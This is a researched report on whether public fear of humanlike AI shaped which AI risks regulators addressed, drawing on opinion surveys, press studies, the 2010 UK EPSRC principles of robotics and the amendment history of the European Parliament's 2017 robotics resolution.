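# How public fears about humanlike AI shaped which risks institutions chose to regulate

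## The question and the evidence that could answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as recognising speech, translating or sorting job applications. Between 2010 and 2026, research funders, parliaments, companies, armed forces and international organisations wrote rules for it. Most of the early texts were principle documents, which are non-binding statements of the values AI should respect. Binding laws came later. Many people had encountered AI in stories long before they encountered it at work, and storytellers often gave the machines bodies. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, an account of four workshops that Britain's national academy of sciences ran with a Cambridge research centre in 2017 and 2018, traces this habit from the golden maidservants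 of Homer's *Iliad* to the *Terminator* films. It also discusses Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), whose monster is not a machine but gave later writers the plot in which a creation rises against its maker.

Researchers who count the principles in these documents keep finding that fairness and transparency are among the most common. One explanation, which this report calls the steering claim, is that fears of humanlike machines, like the robots in films, moved institutions towards fairness and transparency and away from the risks of dangerous capabilities and loss of control.

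People who fear the Terminator fear a machine that nobody can stop, so we would expect this fear to push loss of control up the list of risks to regulate. The claim that it steered officials away from loss of control can be true only if they reacted against the fear. Perhaps the subject came to look silly, and serious people avoided it. Or perhaps officials wrote about trustworthy, fair and open systems to calm the public.

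Four kinds of document bear on the question: company principles, military principles, parliamentary resolutions and laws, and agreements between governments. Parliaments publish amendments, so a reader can often see which passage was removed and who wanted to remove it. Companies and defence ministries mostly publish finished texts, so the evidence has to come from later revisions or from people who were present at the drafting. An agreement among dozens of governments is weak evidence of public opinion in any one of their countries.

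### Humanlike framing, and the risks it might displace

Humanlike framing, which academics call anthropomorphism, means describing or picturing AI as a being with a human form, mind, feelings or will. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, in which a maker deliberately gives a system a name, a voice or a habit of writing "I". Legislators can restrict such design, but they can't stop users from imagining a mind behind the system. The review also divides what people attribute to minds into agency, such as planning and self-control, and experience, such as pain and pleasure. Popular fears differ in the same way. Fear of a Terminator involves attributing only agency to a machine, while fear of a robot that wants rights involves attributing experience as well and raises different legal questions.

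The other part of the claim concerns the risks. In these documents, fairness chiefly means that automated decisions should not discriminate between groups. Capability risk is harm from what a system can do, such as helping to build weapons or attack computer networks. Even a system that obeys every instruction can pose this risk if the wrong person gives the instructions. Loss of control, the only one of these risks that looks much like the films, is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct a system.

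Transparency is a remedy rather than a risk, and it can mean either disclosure or explanation. Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and explanation means being able to give the reasons for an automated decision. A fear of lifelike machines bears directly on disclosure and hardly at all on explanation. *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by a select committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, opens with an imagined day in which you ring your bank, someone named Sarah helps you order a new card, and you then realise that Sarah is software. Disclosure addresses that unease. When a program with no voice or face turns down a mortgage application, the applicant wants to know the reasons, and that demand doesn't come from the kind of fear found in *Frankenstein*.

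Even a disclosure rule counts as evidence of a fear of humanlike machines only when it covers machines that someone might mistake for a person. The House of Lords committee heard from witnesses who wanted chatbots to identify themselves, but it recommended a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI is making "significant or sensitive decisions" about them. Its members argued that people cannot otherwise tell whether they are being treated fairly, or challenge a decision. Because the scheme is about decisions and its purpose is fairness, it does not meet this test.

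### Three possible answers

When an official writes AI principles in a year when newspapers are full of stories about killer robots, how, if at all, does public fear affect what the official writes?

Officials may dismiss the fears as science fiction and write about present harms instead. If so, drafts should lose their long-term passages before the final version, and prefaces should contrast the films with reality. Some officials did talk this way. In 2016, when a House of Commons committee reported on robotics, its acting chair, Tania Mathias, said AI had some way to go before it matched the robots of *Star Wars*, according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. Two years later, the Lords committee wrote that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Dismissal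 is the only one of the three answers that would make the whole steering claim true.

The Lords report also shows that a dismissal can be partial. It set aside superintelligence and the idea of a machine with its own plans, but it still addressed dangerous capabilities. Its chapter on mitigating risks has sections on criminal misuse and autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action).

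Alternatively, institutions may write the fear into their regulatory texts. The record should then contain rules on machine identity, limits on emotional attachment to machines, arguments over whether a robot can be a legal person, and requirements for human control. The European Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution, which names Frankenstein's monster in its recitals, is the obvious place to look. If institutions usually respond this way, the steering claim is at best half right, because it correctly predicts that disclosure gains ground but wrongly predicts that human control loses it.

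Or the fear may make no difference, and officials may follow existing law, their expert advisers or industry whatever the polls show. Evidence for this would be wording that drafters carried over from older statutes, similar rules in countries where public opinion differs, and rules that stay the same when opinion changes.

Dismissal and no effect are hard to tell apart because both can produce the same final document. A text that covers discrimination but not superintelligence could come from an official who found superintelligence embarrassing, or from a lawyer who started with discrimination law and never thought of it. Only the drafting history, meaning the successive versions of a text and the amendments between them, can distinguish the two, and sometimes even that is not enough. A committee may delete a passage on long-term risk because newspapers had made the subject seem ridiculous,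 or because its scientific advisers thought the passage was wrong. (In 2018, the Royal Society's contributors thought humanlike AI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all.) If no reason was recorded, the deletion is weak evidence for either explanation.

### What people feared, and what officials thought they feared

Measured opinion is what surveys at the time found people thought. Presumed opinion is what officials and experts believed the public feared, whether or not surveys showed it. The two can differ greatly, and the people who draft regulations work from presumed opinion.

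The Lords report gives two accounts of public attitudes to AI. Many AI researchers told the committee that the public had an unduly negative view, which they blamed largely on Hollywood and sensational reporting. Some witnesses feared a repeat of the hostility to genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s and 2000s. But the Royal Society told the committee that participants in its public discussions of machine learning were broadly pragmatic. They wanted to know who was using the technology, who would benefit, and whether a human took part in the decision. The committee only partly sided with the researchers, concluding that government should not try to promote "an entirely positive view" of AI and should explain the risks.

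In March 2024, peers were still hearing that *The Terminator* had shaped hopes and fears about AI, Lynch (2024) reported in *Hollywood has ‘helped to fan flames of fear about AI’, peers hear*. Politicians had some reason to believe this. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*, a speech to the Lords, Holmes recalled that journalists wanted only one of the lines the 2018 committee gave the press, something like "Killer robots will destroy humanity". But this is evidence about newspapers, and politicians who read the headlines learn what editors expect to sell.

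The same thing happened earlier in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, the sociologist Arie Rip described how people in that field took the GM dispute as a guide to how the public reacts to any new technology. According to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post about Rip's work on the blog Soft Machines, insiders assumed the public was much more afraid than studies found, and worried that a film of Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* would set off a backlash. Rip called this nanophobia-phobia. Other groups misjudge the public too. In *Elites Misperceive the Public*, a Niskanen Center podcast interview, the political scientist Alexander Furnas presented research showing that American officials, lobbyists and media figures all overestimate how much the public agrees with them.

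A drafter can ignore every poll and still write for a public they imagine is terrified of robots, which complicates the test for "no effect". The Royal Society's contributors thought policymakers might respond to stories that resonate with the public, or be influenced by the stories directly. That idea came from workshop discussion, though, not from a study of any particular law. Some participants in the same workshops thought fear of nuclear power had helped to build a concern for safety into the industry, which runs against the steering claim.

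### How surveys mislead

The worst fault of opinion polls is the closed list, because people who are asked how much each of six worries troubles them will say that most of them do. Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović (2022), in *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?*, avoided this by asking Germans an open question about the most important issues with AI, in 15 surveys between May 2020 and April 2021 with a total of 14,988 respondents. Most respondents were not concerned with AI. Those who had thought about it mostly named applications, such as self-driving cars. Fairness, accountability and transparency came last among the ethical issues. The European Commission and others had already put these values in their guidelines, so it is hard to argue, at least for Germany, that officials wrote about fairness because the public was asking for it.

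Low awareness is a related problem. A 2017 survey for the Royal Society, which the Lords committee cited, found that 89% of respondents knew of at least one application of machine learning, but only 9% had heard the term. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, questioned 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 and left "AI" undefined. Respondents who had never heard of it got a much shorter questionnaire, so most of the results describe people who had. (In an earlier American pilot, the team gave a definition in one version and none in the other, and later answers came out much the same, which is reassuring about definitions if not about awareness.)

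The word "robot" also makes polls hard to interpret. In March 2016 the British Science Association published a poll that grouped robots with AI. According to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), 36% of the British public believed that AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity, and 46% opposed giving robots or AI a personality. We can't tell from the wording whether the second group was thinking of a metal man or a voice on the phone, and the claim that fears of humanlike AI steered regulation depends on that distinction. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) more broadly criticizes most studies for treating AI as a single thing instead of asking about particular uses.

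The evidence on public attitudes since 2010 has two gaps. First, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys, and found almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence, the kind of broadly capable system that loss-of-control worries usually involve. Second, opinion changes over time, so a poll from 2023 is weak evidence of what the public thought when the drafters of 2018 were working. The UK government's tracking survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, recorded growing pessimism about AI's effect on society after chatbots spread in late 2022, even as more people reported understanding AI.

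### What the newspapers and the films had put in people's heads

The longest series of evidence comes from the press. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each paragraph on how relevant it was to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was, then marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

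Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of AI articles mentioning fear of losing control grew to more than triple its 1980s level, but the fear was mentioned only 231 times in three decades. The researchers counted a mention if even one worker marked it, and when they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one label in five was false. To check whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, they trained a program on the labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where the pattern was similar.

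The categories limit what the series can show about steering. The researchers defined loss of control with examples from films, Skynet (the rogue computer in the *Terminator* films) and *Ex Machina*, so the count cannot separate the risk from its humanlike portrayal. They also had no category for discrimination or privacy, so the figures would not show whether worry about biased algorithms had also tripled.

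In *Scary Robots*, a UK survey, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked more directly about popular stories. They presented eight short narratives about AI, four hopes and four fears, to a weighted online panel of 1,078 people. The 85% who had heard of AI reported whether they knew each story, how they felt about it on a scale from concerned to excited, and whether they thought it likely.

| Narrative, in brief | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Think it likely |
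|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: computers take over everyday tasks | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: machines replace people at work and in company | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising: computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
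| Alienation: people come to prefer AI to each other | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Immortality: AI medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity: enhanced bodies become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Fear of being overpowered was fairly common, and 30% of people thought it likely, against 16% who thought it unlikely. But more people worried about being replaced at work or by a machine companion. The researchers acknowledge that the wording of those two items overlapped, so their scores are hard to separate. The uprising story that respondents read was about "computers", with no body or face, which suggests that people do not need a humanlike robot to worry about control.

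Still, 25% of the 622 respondents who described AI in their own words mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*, too few to settle whether films had any effect. Cave and colleagues, like the Royal Society's contributors, worried that picturing AI with a body might draw the public towards "gun-toting killer robots" and away from algorithmic bias, which is the reverse of the steering claim. Both effects could be real if the public focused on robots and officials, having noticed or assumed this, focused on other risks.

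## The UK research councils' robot principles, 2010

In late September 2010, about 25 people met at a hotel in the New Forest, in southern England, to discuss the ethics of robots. Two public bodies that fund British university research, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), hosted the meeting. The group included roboticists, lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and scholars of performance. They drew up five principles for people who design, build and use robots, which the EPSRC published online in 2011.

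In *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* (2010), Alan Winfield, a roboticist who took part in the retreat, traced it to a session of the EPSRC's Societal Issues Panel the previous November, where he and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey had spoken. In his statement to the panel, which he later posted (Winfield 2010), he argued that robots deserve special concern because they combine two qualities that other machines have separately. A thermostat acts on its own within limits, and a Ferrari stirs the emotions, but an intelligent robot does both, and people may even come to depend on it.

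### A fear of rejection and a fear of attachment

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who helped write the principles, gives the fullest account of why the councils called the meeting. According to her 2016 paper, *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, officials worried that the British public might reject robotics as it had rejected GM food, and told the participants that this would be a severe threat to the economy. The government was also concerned about particular people who had been promoting fear of robots in the media, and it wanted to turn attention towards safety. It hadn't asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time, so they spent much of the last day writing one.

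Bryson credits the participants with two ideas the officials had not asked for: robots are not responsible parties under the law, and nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. She recalls striking agreement among the academics that the greatest moral danger of robots was their charisma. People were so eager to identify with machines that a company or government could present a robot as responsible for human lives, or even as a substitute for them.

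The officials worried that the public would dislike robots too much, while the academics worried that people would like them too much. The officials' worry led to the meeting, but according to Bryson, the principles included disclosure because of the academics' worry.

She was writing more than five years later, though she says she checked her reconstruction with other authors and they agreed. A post from the week of the retreat supports part of her account. In *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010), the technology lawyer Lilian Edwards wrote that British and American society had an inherited fear of the "runaway killer robot" and would need a lot of reassurance to avoid the kind of backlash that had met GM crops and the MMR vaccine. Edwards doesn't say where the comparison came from, so her post shows that people at the retreat were thinking about GM but not that officials had raised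 it. When a reader objected that existing law already covered her rules, Edwards largely agreed and replied that the rules were a blueprint for designers and users, meant "above all, to reassure the public".

*Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints the 2011 text, in which the group gave its official aims. It hoped to win public trust, increase the benefits to the public and commerce, and prevent unintended consequences. It said that science fiction and media images dominated what people knew about robots. The group mentioned genetic modification (GM) in only one of its seven "high-level messages" to researchers, where it warned that roboticists who ignored irresponsible colleagues could end up like GM scientists, whose statements to the press no longer had any effect. In another message, it promised to contact journalists who published erroneous stories.

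Judging by the available sources, the officials were acting on presumed public opinion. Boden and colleagues cite no survey, and neither does Edwards. Bryson describes the economic threat as something "we were told". The EPSRC may have had polling that it didn't share, but the surveys that later writers cite came after the retreat. In August 2013, Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* reported that Sciencewise, the UK's centre for public dialogue on science policy, had commissioned a set of reports to find out. Winfield, in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Alan Winfield*, later told a parliamentary inquiry that public fears were well understood and often misplaced, citing a Eurobarometer poll that also postdated the retreat.

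Michael Szollosy, a researcher at Sheffield Robotics, recalled in Robohub's *Lessons from Brexit and learning to better communicate robotics research and innovation* (2016) that when he began studying public perceptions, he was assigned the question "Why are we afraid of robots?", which takes the fear for granted. He wrote that many roboticists were desperate to avoid battles like those over genetically modified (GM) food, which newspapers had called "Frankenstein foods". Rip found that nanotechnologists had drawn the same lesson from GM.

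The comparison had an obvious weakness, and Edwards's own post contains it. She pointed out that millions of robots were already in use, including robot vacuum cleaners. People were choosing to buy those for their homes, which is hard to square with a public on the verge of a GM-style revolt. (A vacuum cleaner has no face, of course, and the retreat was more concerned with robots that would care for children and the elderly.)

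### Rewriting Asimov

The group started from the best-known rules for robots, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov introduced in a 1942 short story. Under his three laws, a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

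Boden and colleagues gave several reasons why Asimov's laws don't work. A robot can't know every way a person might come to harm, and even people misunderstand instructions. Asimov's own plots depend on loopholes in the laws. Their most important objection was that the laws treat robots as if they were people, when any real law has to bind the humans who make and use robots. Edwards credited Winfield with the resulting idea of laws for roboticists.

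| Principle, in brief | Asimov's law | What the group corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons: nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security | Do no harm | A robot can't be guilty of killing, so the duty falls on whoever might build one as a weapon |
| Compliance: humans are the responsible agents, and should design and run robots to respect existing law and rights, including privacy | Obey orders | Even obedience implies a moral agent, so people have to do the obeying, and what they obey is the law |
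| Products: makers should use processes that assure a robot's safety and security | Protect yourself | A robot has no self to protect, so the rule protects people from badly made robots |
| Disclosure: robots should not deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent | None | Users need to know that a robot is an ordinary product |
| Legal responsibility: people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot | None | Somebody always owns the machine and answers for it |

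Edwards posted her version of the principles the day after the retreat. It has only the first three, and she explained that a small group including Winfield and Bryson had then added two more, on transparency and attribution. Her third law allowed robots "a reasonable capacity to safeguard their integrity", a remnant of Asimov's law of self-protection. The published version omits that clause. Boden and colleagues explain that the group deleted a phrase protecting the right of manufacturers or owners to build in self-defence because it did not think a robot should ever be "armed" to protect itself. They noted that this was stricter than existing law.

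The national security exception was the other point of dispute. Bryson writes that most of those present would have preferred a plain ban on killing, but armed forces were already using robots as weapons, and a principle everyone knew to be false would have made a poor opening. Winfield said in the comments under *Revisiting Asimov* (2011) that he was least happy with this part. He hoped the compromise would lead roboticists who did military work to accept the rest instead of rejecting the whole list.

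### What the principles cover and what they leave out

The commentary on disclosure deals with people who become attached to a robot toy. Boden and colleagues thought robot companions could comfort people who are unable to keep a pet, and they accepted that a robot might sometimes give an impression of real intelligence. But a manufacturer could claim that the robot had needs and charge an attached user for meeting them. So they wanted to guarantee a way for anyone to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, perhaps through a bar-code or a public register. They found this the hardest of the five rules to word clearly and debated it at length. Edwards had similar cases in mind, including dementia patients who think a robot is alive and a child whose real dog starves because the robot dog gets all the attention.

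This rule concerns humanlike, or at least lifelike, machines. The rule on legal responsibility addresses the same confusion. The group thought robots should be treated like cars, which have a registered keeper, rather than like cats, whose owners don't have to register. Edwards told her critical reader that these two late additions were the only rules that went even slightly beyond existing law.

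Neither addition fits the steering claim well, because neither concerns fairness. None of the five principles mentions discrimination, although the general reference to fundamental rights could cover it, and none requires an explanation of a robot's decisions. Capability risk does appear, both in the rule on weapons and in one of the seven messages, which raises the question of whether open-source software needs limits once "script kiddies", amateur hackers who run other people's programs, can get hold of robots.

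The main gap in the principles is the risk that a system grows beyond its makers' control. They address the possibility that robots might learn, adapt and do things their designers hadn't foreseen, but only as a question of whom to blame. They mention off-switches once, as an example of how a designer might respect people's rights. When a reader of Winfield's blog raised the problem of growing autonomy in 2011, Winfield answered that designers would have to go to great lengths to assure safety, and compared future robots to domestic animals, which we expect to be safe but not to make moral judgments.

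Tony Prescott, a roboticist at Sheffield, thought this gap was a mistake. In *Robots are not just tools* (2017), he argued that calling robots "just tools" implicitly dismisses the possibility of AI with human-level intelligence or beyond, and that people who accept this view may miss the early signs of such a system. He added that members of the public asked him about these scenarios more than almost anything else. Insisting that robots are tools might not calm them, and could seem condescending.

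Prescott's reading is the best support for the steering claim in this case. The officials did want to move attention away from frightening stories, and calling robots products helps to do that. But the surviving drafts contain no deleted passage on runaway machines, and the participants gave other reasons for omitting the subject. Edwards wrote that robots could not follow or reason about commands in ordinary language and would not in the foreseeable future. Language models have since made that forecast outdated. Bryson told a reader that the rules were about the immediate present, and that she had never thought the argument about superintelligence illogical. The participants left out loss of control because they were writing for the robots of 2010. It is impossible to tell from what they published whether the officials' wishes made that choice easier.

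### Objections to the principles

In April 2016 a British society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to review the principles. According to Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, participants voted on fourteen proposed amendments and reflections and adopted nine. They agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending through a "thorough and inclusive process".

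Szollosy made the most sweeping objection, arguing in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017) that the principles had failed to last because the people at the retreat did not begin with an adequate understanding of what it means to be human. His subtitle calls this an obsolete humanism. Bryson's paper for the same workshop answers a narrower complaint, that the disclosure rule denies robots could ever be more than ordinary machines. She replied that people design AI, and that being designed by people is part of what makes something a machine. If AI ever did change what it means to be a machine, telling users about its new nature would still satisfy the rule. This seems right about the rule's wording, but it does not address Szollosy's objection to how the people at the retreat understood humans.

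Some roboticists made the practical objection that a robot meant to relieve loneliness may need to deceive. Bryson treated this as a question for experiment. She doubted that emotional engagement requires deception, because people become attached to fictional characters and to objects that plainly can't think. If experiments showed that it did, people could weigh the drawbacks against the benefits.

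But the same observation suggests that disclosure is a weak protection. Prescott, who also directs a company that develops companion robots, cited a 1944 experiment in which viewers saw intentions and emotions in animated geometric shapes. If people respond to shapes this way, labelling a robot as a machine may not change much. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, called the principle "a step in the right direction" but argued that people can be deceived even when nobody intends it. Some dementia patients given baby dolls as therapy believe the dolls are real and give up their own beds for them. Two other critics, Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, who helped write the principles, count it as deception only when a designer deliberately makes people believe that a robot is a real person or animal.

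Edwards herself came to think the disclosure rule was too narrow. Schafer and Edwards (2017), in *I Spy, with my Little Sensor*, pointed out that a robot with humanlike eyes invites people to assume that it sees only what is in front of it, when it may be sensing heat in every direction. Someone who knows it is a machine can still step behind it, wrongly expecting privacy. They wanted designers to reveal what a robot can sense, and linked this to the wider problem of making its algorithms transparent.

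### From the principles to a British Standard

The principles had no legal force, but they reached the people who write technical standards. In April 2016 the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots. Winfield served on the working group and Bryson attended two or three of its meetings. According to Bryson (2016), the guide was "heavily influenced by the principles". It lists anthropomorphism and deception, whether intentional or not, as ethical hazards. An engineer who follows it therefore has to consider a robot's humanlike qualities as a possible source of harm.

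In a note added in 2023, Bryson wrote that the principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are the same five in a slightly different order, with human wellbeing in place of the rule on weapons. She is describing the influence of her own work, and the OECD's list names fairness, which the 2010 list does not.

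## The European Parliament's robotics resolution, 2016–2017

The British group treated science fiction as a source of mistaken beliefs, but the European Parliament opened its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution it adopted on 16 February that year, with fiction and legend. The text begins with Frankenstein's monster, followed by Pygmalion, the sculptor of Greek myth whose statue came to life; the Golem, a clay servant in the Jewish legends of Prague; and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose 1920 play gave the machines their name. It cites these stories as evidence that people "have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines".

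In the European Union, normally only the Commission, its executive, can propose laws, but the Parliament can ask it to. In January 2015 the Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robots and AI to prepare a request. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and negotiates changes to it. She mainly wanted a law on civil liability, which would decide who pays when a robot causes harm. Her draft also proposed an ethical charter for engineers and a European agency for robotics. The committee approved an amended version in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, according to EACCNY's *Robots*, a reprint of the Parliament's press release. The full Parliament passed it the next month by a large majority. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission could decline the request.

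This case is unusually useful because the earlier versions survive. The European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) is dated 31 May. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) lists 132 changes that committee members proposed that October. It shows each change beside the original wording, with its sponsors' names but not their reasons. The draft and the adopted text both have lettered recitals, which give the reasons for acting, followed by numbered paragraphs, which state what the Parliament wants.

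### The warning about superintelligence

In one recital, Delvaux raised the possibility that AI might surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, she wrote, this might challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation, to stay in charge of its destiny and "to ensure the survival of the species". The adopted text kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

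Committee members proposed five changes to this recital. Dutch liberals Marietje Schaake and Matthijs van Miltenburg and Estonian liberal Kaja Kallas asked to delete it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wanted to keep the statement that AI might surpass people and cut everything after it. Angel Dzhambazki of Bulgaria and Notis Marias of Greece wanted to keep the whole warning with small wording changes. Delvaux herself proposed replacing the timeframe of a few decades with "a long-term perspective" but keeping the passage on control and survival.

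The adopted recital uses Delvaux's longer timescale and, as Voss proposed, omits the warning about control. Delvaux was still trying to keep that warning in October, so its removal looks like a concession on her part.

This fits the steering claim up to a point, because the final text omits the draft's passage on loss of control. But the recital on Frankenstein's monster, which commits nobody to anything, survived the same round of amendments. Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg had also asked to delete it, as had Eleftherios Synadinos of Greece. If members had dropped the warning about control because science fiction embarrassed them, we would expect them to have dropped that recital first.

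The two deletions had different supporters. Synadinos wanted to remove the stories and a recital on Asimov's laws but left the superintelligence passage alone. Voss wanted to remove the superintelligence passage but left the stories and the Asimov recital alone. Only the three liberals objected to both, perhaps because they thought both belonged to fiction or because they thought the forecast was wrong. Marias proposed a new recital noting that scholars such as Stephen Hawking had objected to the development of AI, so at least one member who worried about AI was relying on scientists rather than films. The committee did not adopt his recital.

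Dzhambazki also proposed that the Frankenstein recital say people had fantasised about such machines "as well as feared" them. That amendment failed too, so the recital does not mention fear.

### Who brought in fairness and transparency

The three liberals who wanted to remove the monster also wrote the recital on fairness. They proposed a new clause on machine learning, the technique by which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. After praising its economic benefits, they listed the challenges it raised: "non-discrimination, due process, transparency and understandability in decision-making processes". This became recital H of the adopted text, word for word. Delvaux had also written that Europe needed rules on liability and ethics in particular. The three members replaced "ethics" with transparency and accountability, and the Parliament accepted this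 as well. (In their version such rules "are useful", while in the original they "are necessary". The published sentence has both.)

Some of their other successful amendments removed warnings. The draft's recital on physical safety cited faulty code and the hacking of connected robots as causes for concern. Schaake and van Miltenburg replaced it with one on developers' duty to build in security and ethics from the outset and to accept legal liability for their products. With Kallas, they also rewrote a recital on job losses to robots. Their version, which the Parliament adopted, conceded that lower-skilled jobs were vulnerable but added that automation could free people from monotonous work and bring production back to Europe.

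So a small group of members tried to take out the monster, the threat to the species, the hacked robots and the mass unemployment, and to put in discrimination and transparency. Nothing else in the drafting history fits the steering claim so well. But the group cut alarming passages of every kind, and nobody needs to picture a humanlike machine to worry about hacking or unemployment. Kallas also proposed wording against stifling innovation. The whole set of amendments looks more like a general preference for cautious regulation and individual rights than a reaction to robots in films. (Schaake and van Miltenburg did suggest a European debate on a universal basic income, so they were not indifferent to job losses.)

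Fairness was also in the text before the amendments. Delvaux's draft based its ethical framework on principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including non-discrimination. Because that principle came from existing law, public fear isn't needed to explain its inclusion. The adopted paragraphs also kept the hacking risk. They call for protecting networks of robots against security breaches and devices in the human body against hackers.

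The strongest transparency rule has little to do with machines that look or act like people. Under paragraph 12 of the adopted text, it must always be possible to give the reasons for a decision made with the help of AI if that decision substantially affects someone's life. The Parliament also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind the machine's decisions. The draft had asked designers only to make a robot's decisions traceable and to develop tools for explaining them, "even if limited". The Parliament went further and called for a way to reduce an AI system's computations to a form that humans can understand, which engineers could not do for large neural networks in 2017.

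### Control, attachment and the robot's inner life

Members dropped the warning about control from the recitals but added a demand for control to the paragraphs. In paragraph 3, which was not in the draft, they called it essential to "guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Delvaux had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification" of their results, to find out which risks were real. In the adopted text, members instead called for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities", and for safety evaluations that follow the precautionary principle, the EU doctrine that regulators may act before they have complete evidence of harm.

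Other safeguards appear in both versions. The charter for engineers provides for kill switches and ways to undo a robot's actions, and it forbids users to modify a robot to work as a weapon. Both versions would also subject robots to the EU's export controls on goods with both civil and military uses. These provisions cover loss of control and capability risk, which should be missing if the steering claim is right.

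But paragraph 3 is vague. With the recital on survival gone, a reader could take "control" to mean only a surgeon's right to make the final decision about an operation, which the resolution also requires. Max Andersson, a Swedish Green, successfully proposed a recital on building human control and verification into automated decisions. It directly follows the shortened superintelligence recital and deals with choices such as those of consumers and courts rather than human survival. Members also dropped Delvaux's request that the Commission update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict.

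According to the European Parliament (2017) transcript of the 15 February debate, Michał Boni, speaking for the civil liberties committee, asked for the possibility of registering and monitoring all artificial intelligence. The resolution provides only for a register of advanced robots in the categories that need one.

In paragraph 3, members also called for special attention to the emotional bonds that people, particularly children, the elderly and people with disabilities, might form with robots. Delvaux had discussed attachment only in the draft's explanatory statement, where she wrote that vulnerable people could develop feelings for care robots. The charter adds that robots should be identifiable as robots when they interact with humans, and that designers should not deceive or exploit vulnerable users, which is close to the British principle of 2010. The Parliament did write a fear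 of humanlike machines into this text, and it responded with disclosure and limits on attachment, not fairness. Legislators later turned similar concerns about chatbots into binding law.

While they added these rules, members took much of the humanlike framing out of the draft:

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws | Directed at designers and users until robots become "self-aware", if ever | Directed at designers and users, with no mention of self-awareness |
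| A robot that learns from people | Has an "education" and a "teacher" | Has "training" and a "trainer" |
| A robot's choices | "Independent decisions" | "Quasi-independent decisions" |
| Legal responsibility | "Robots' liability" | Liability for damage that robots cause |
| What counts as a smart robot | Gains autonomy through sensors or data, has a physical form, adapts | The same, plus "absence of life in the biological sense" |

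Dzhambazki had also proposed a recital on machines with the capacity "to think" and decide independently. The Parliament adopted it with "to think" changed to "to be trained". Kalogeraki (2017) reported in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* that, in the plenary debate, Delvaux began by making clear that robots were not human and that nobody intended to treat them as human.

The members who removed humanlike language from the resolution remained as concerned about losing control of robots. Comodini Cachia and Boni, who proposed dropping the words about self-awareness, wanted Asimov's laws to apply to robots with built-in autonomy and self-learning.

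### Electronic persons

The resolution later became notorious mainly for the idea of legal personality for robots. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights and duties in its own name. A company, the usual example, can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, although it has no mind.

Delvaux proposed considering legal personhood for robots because of a gap in liability law. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, a victim had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. A robot that learns from its own experience might injure someone even though it had no defect when it left the factory and its owner gave no careless order. The victim might then have nobody to claim against. The draft asked the Commission to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for those who paid into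 the fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last was to create "electronic persons with specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good any damage they caused.

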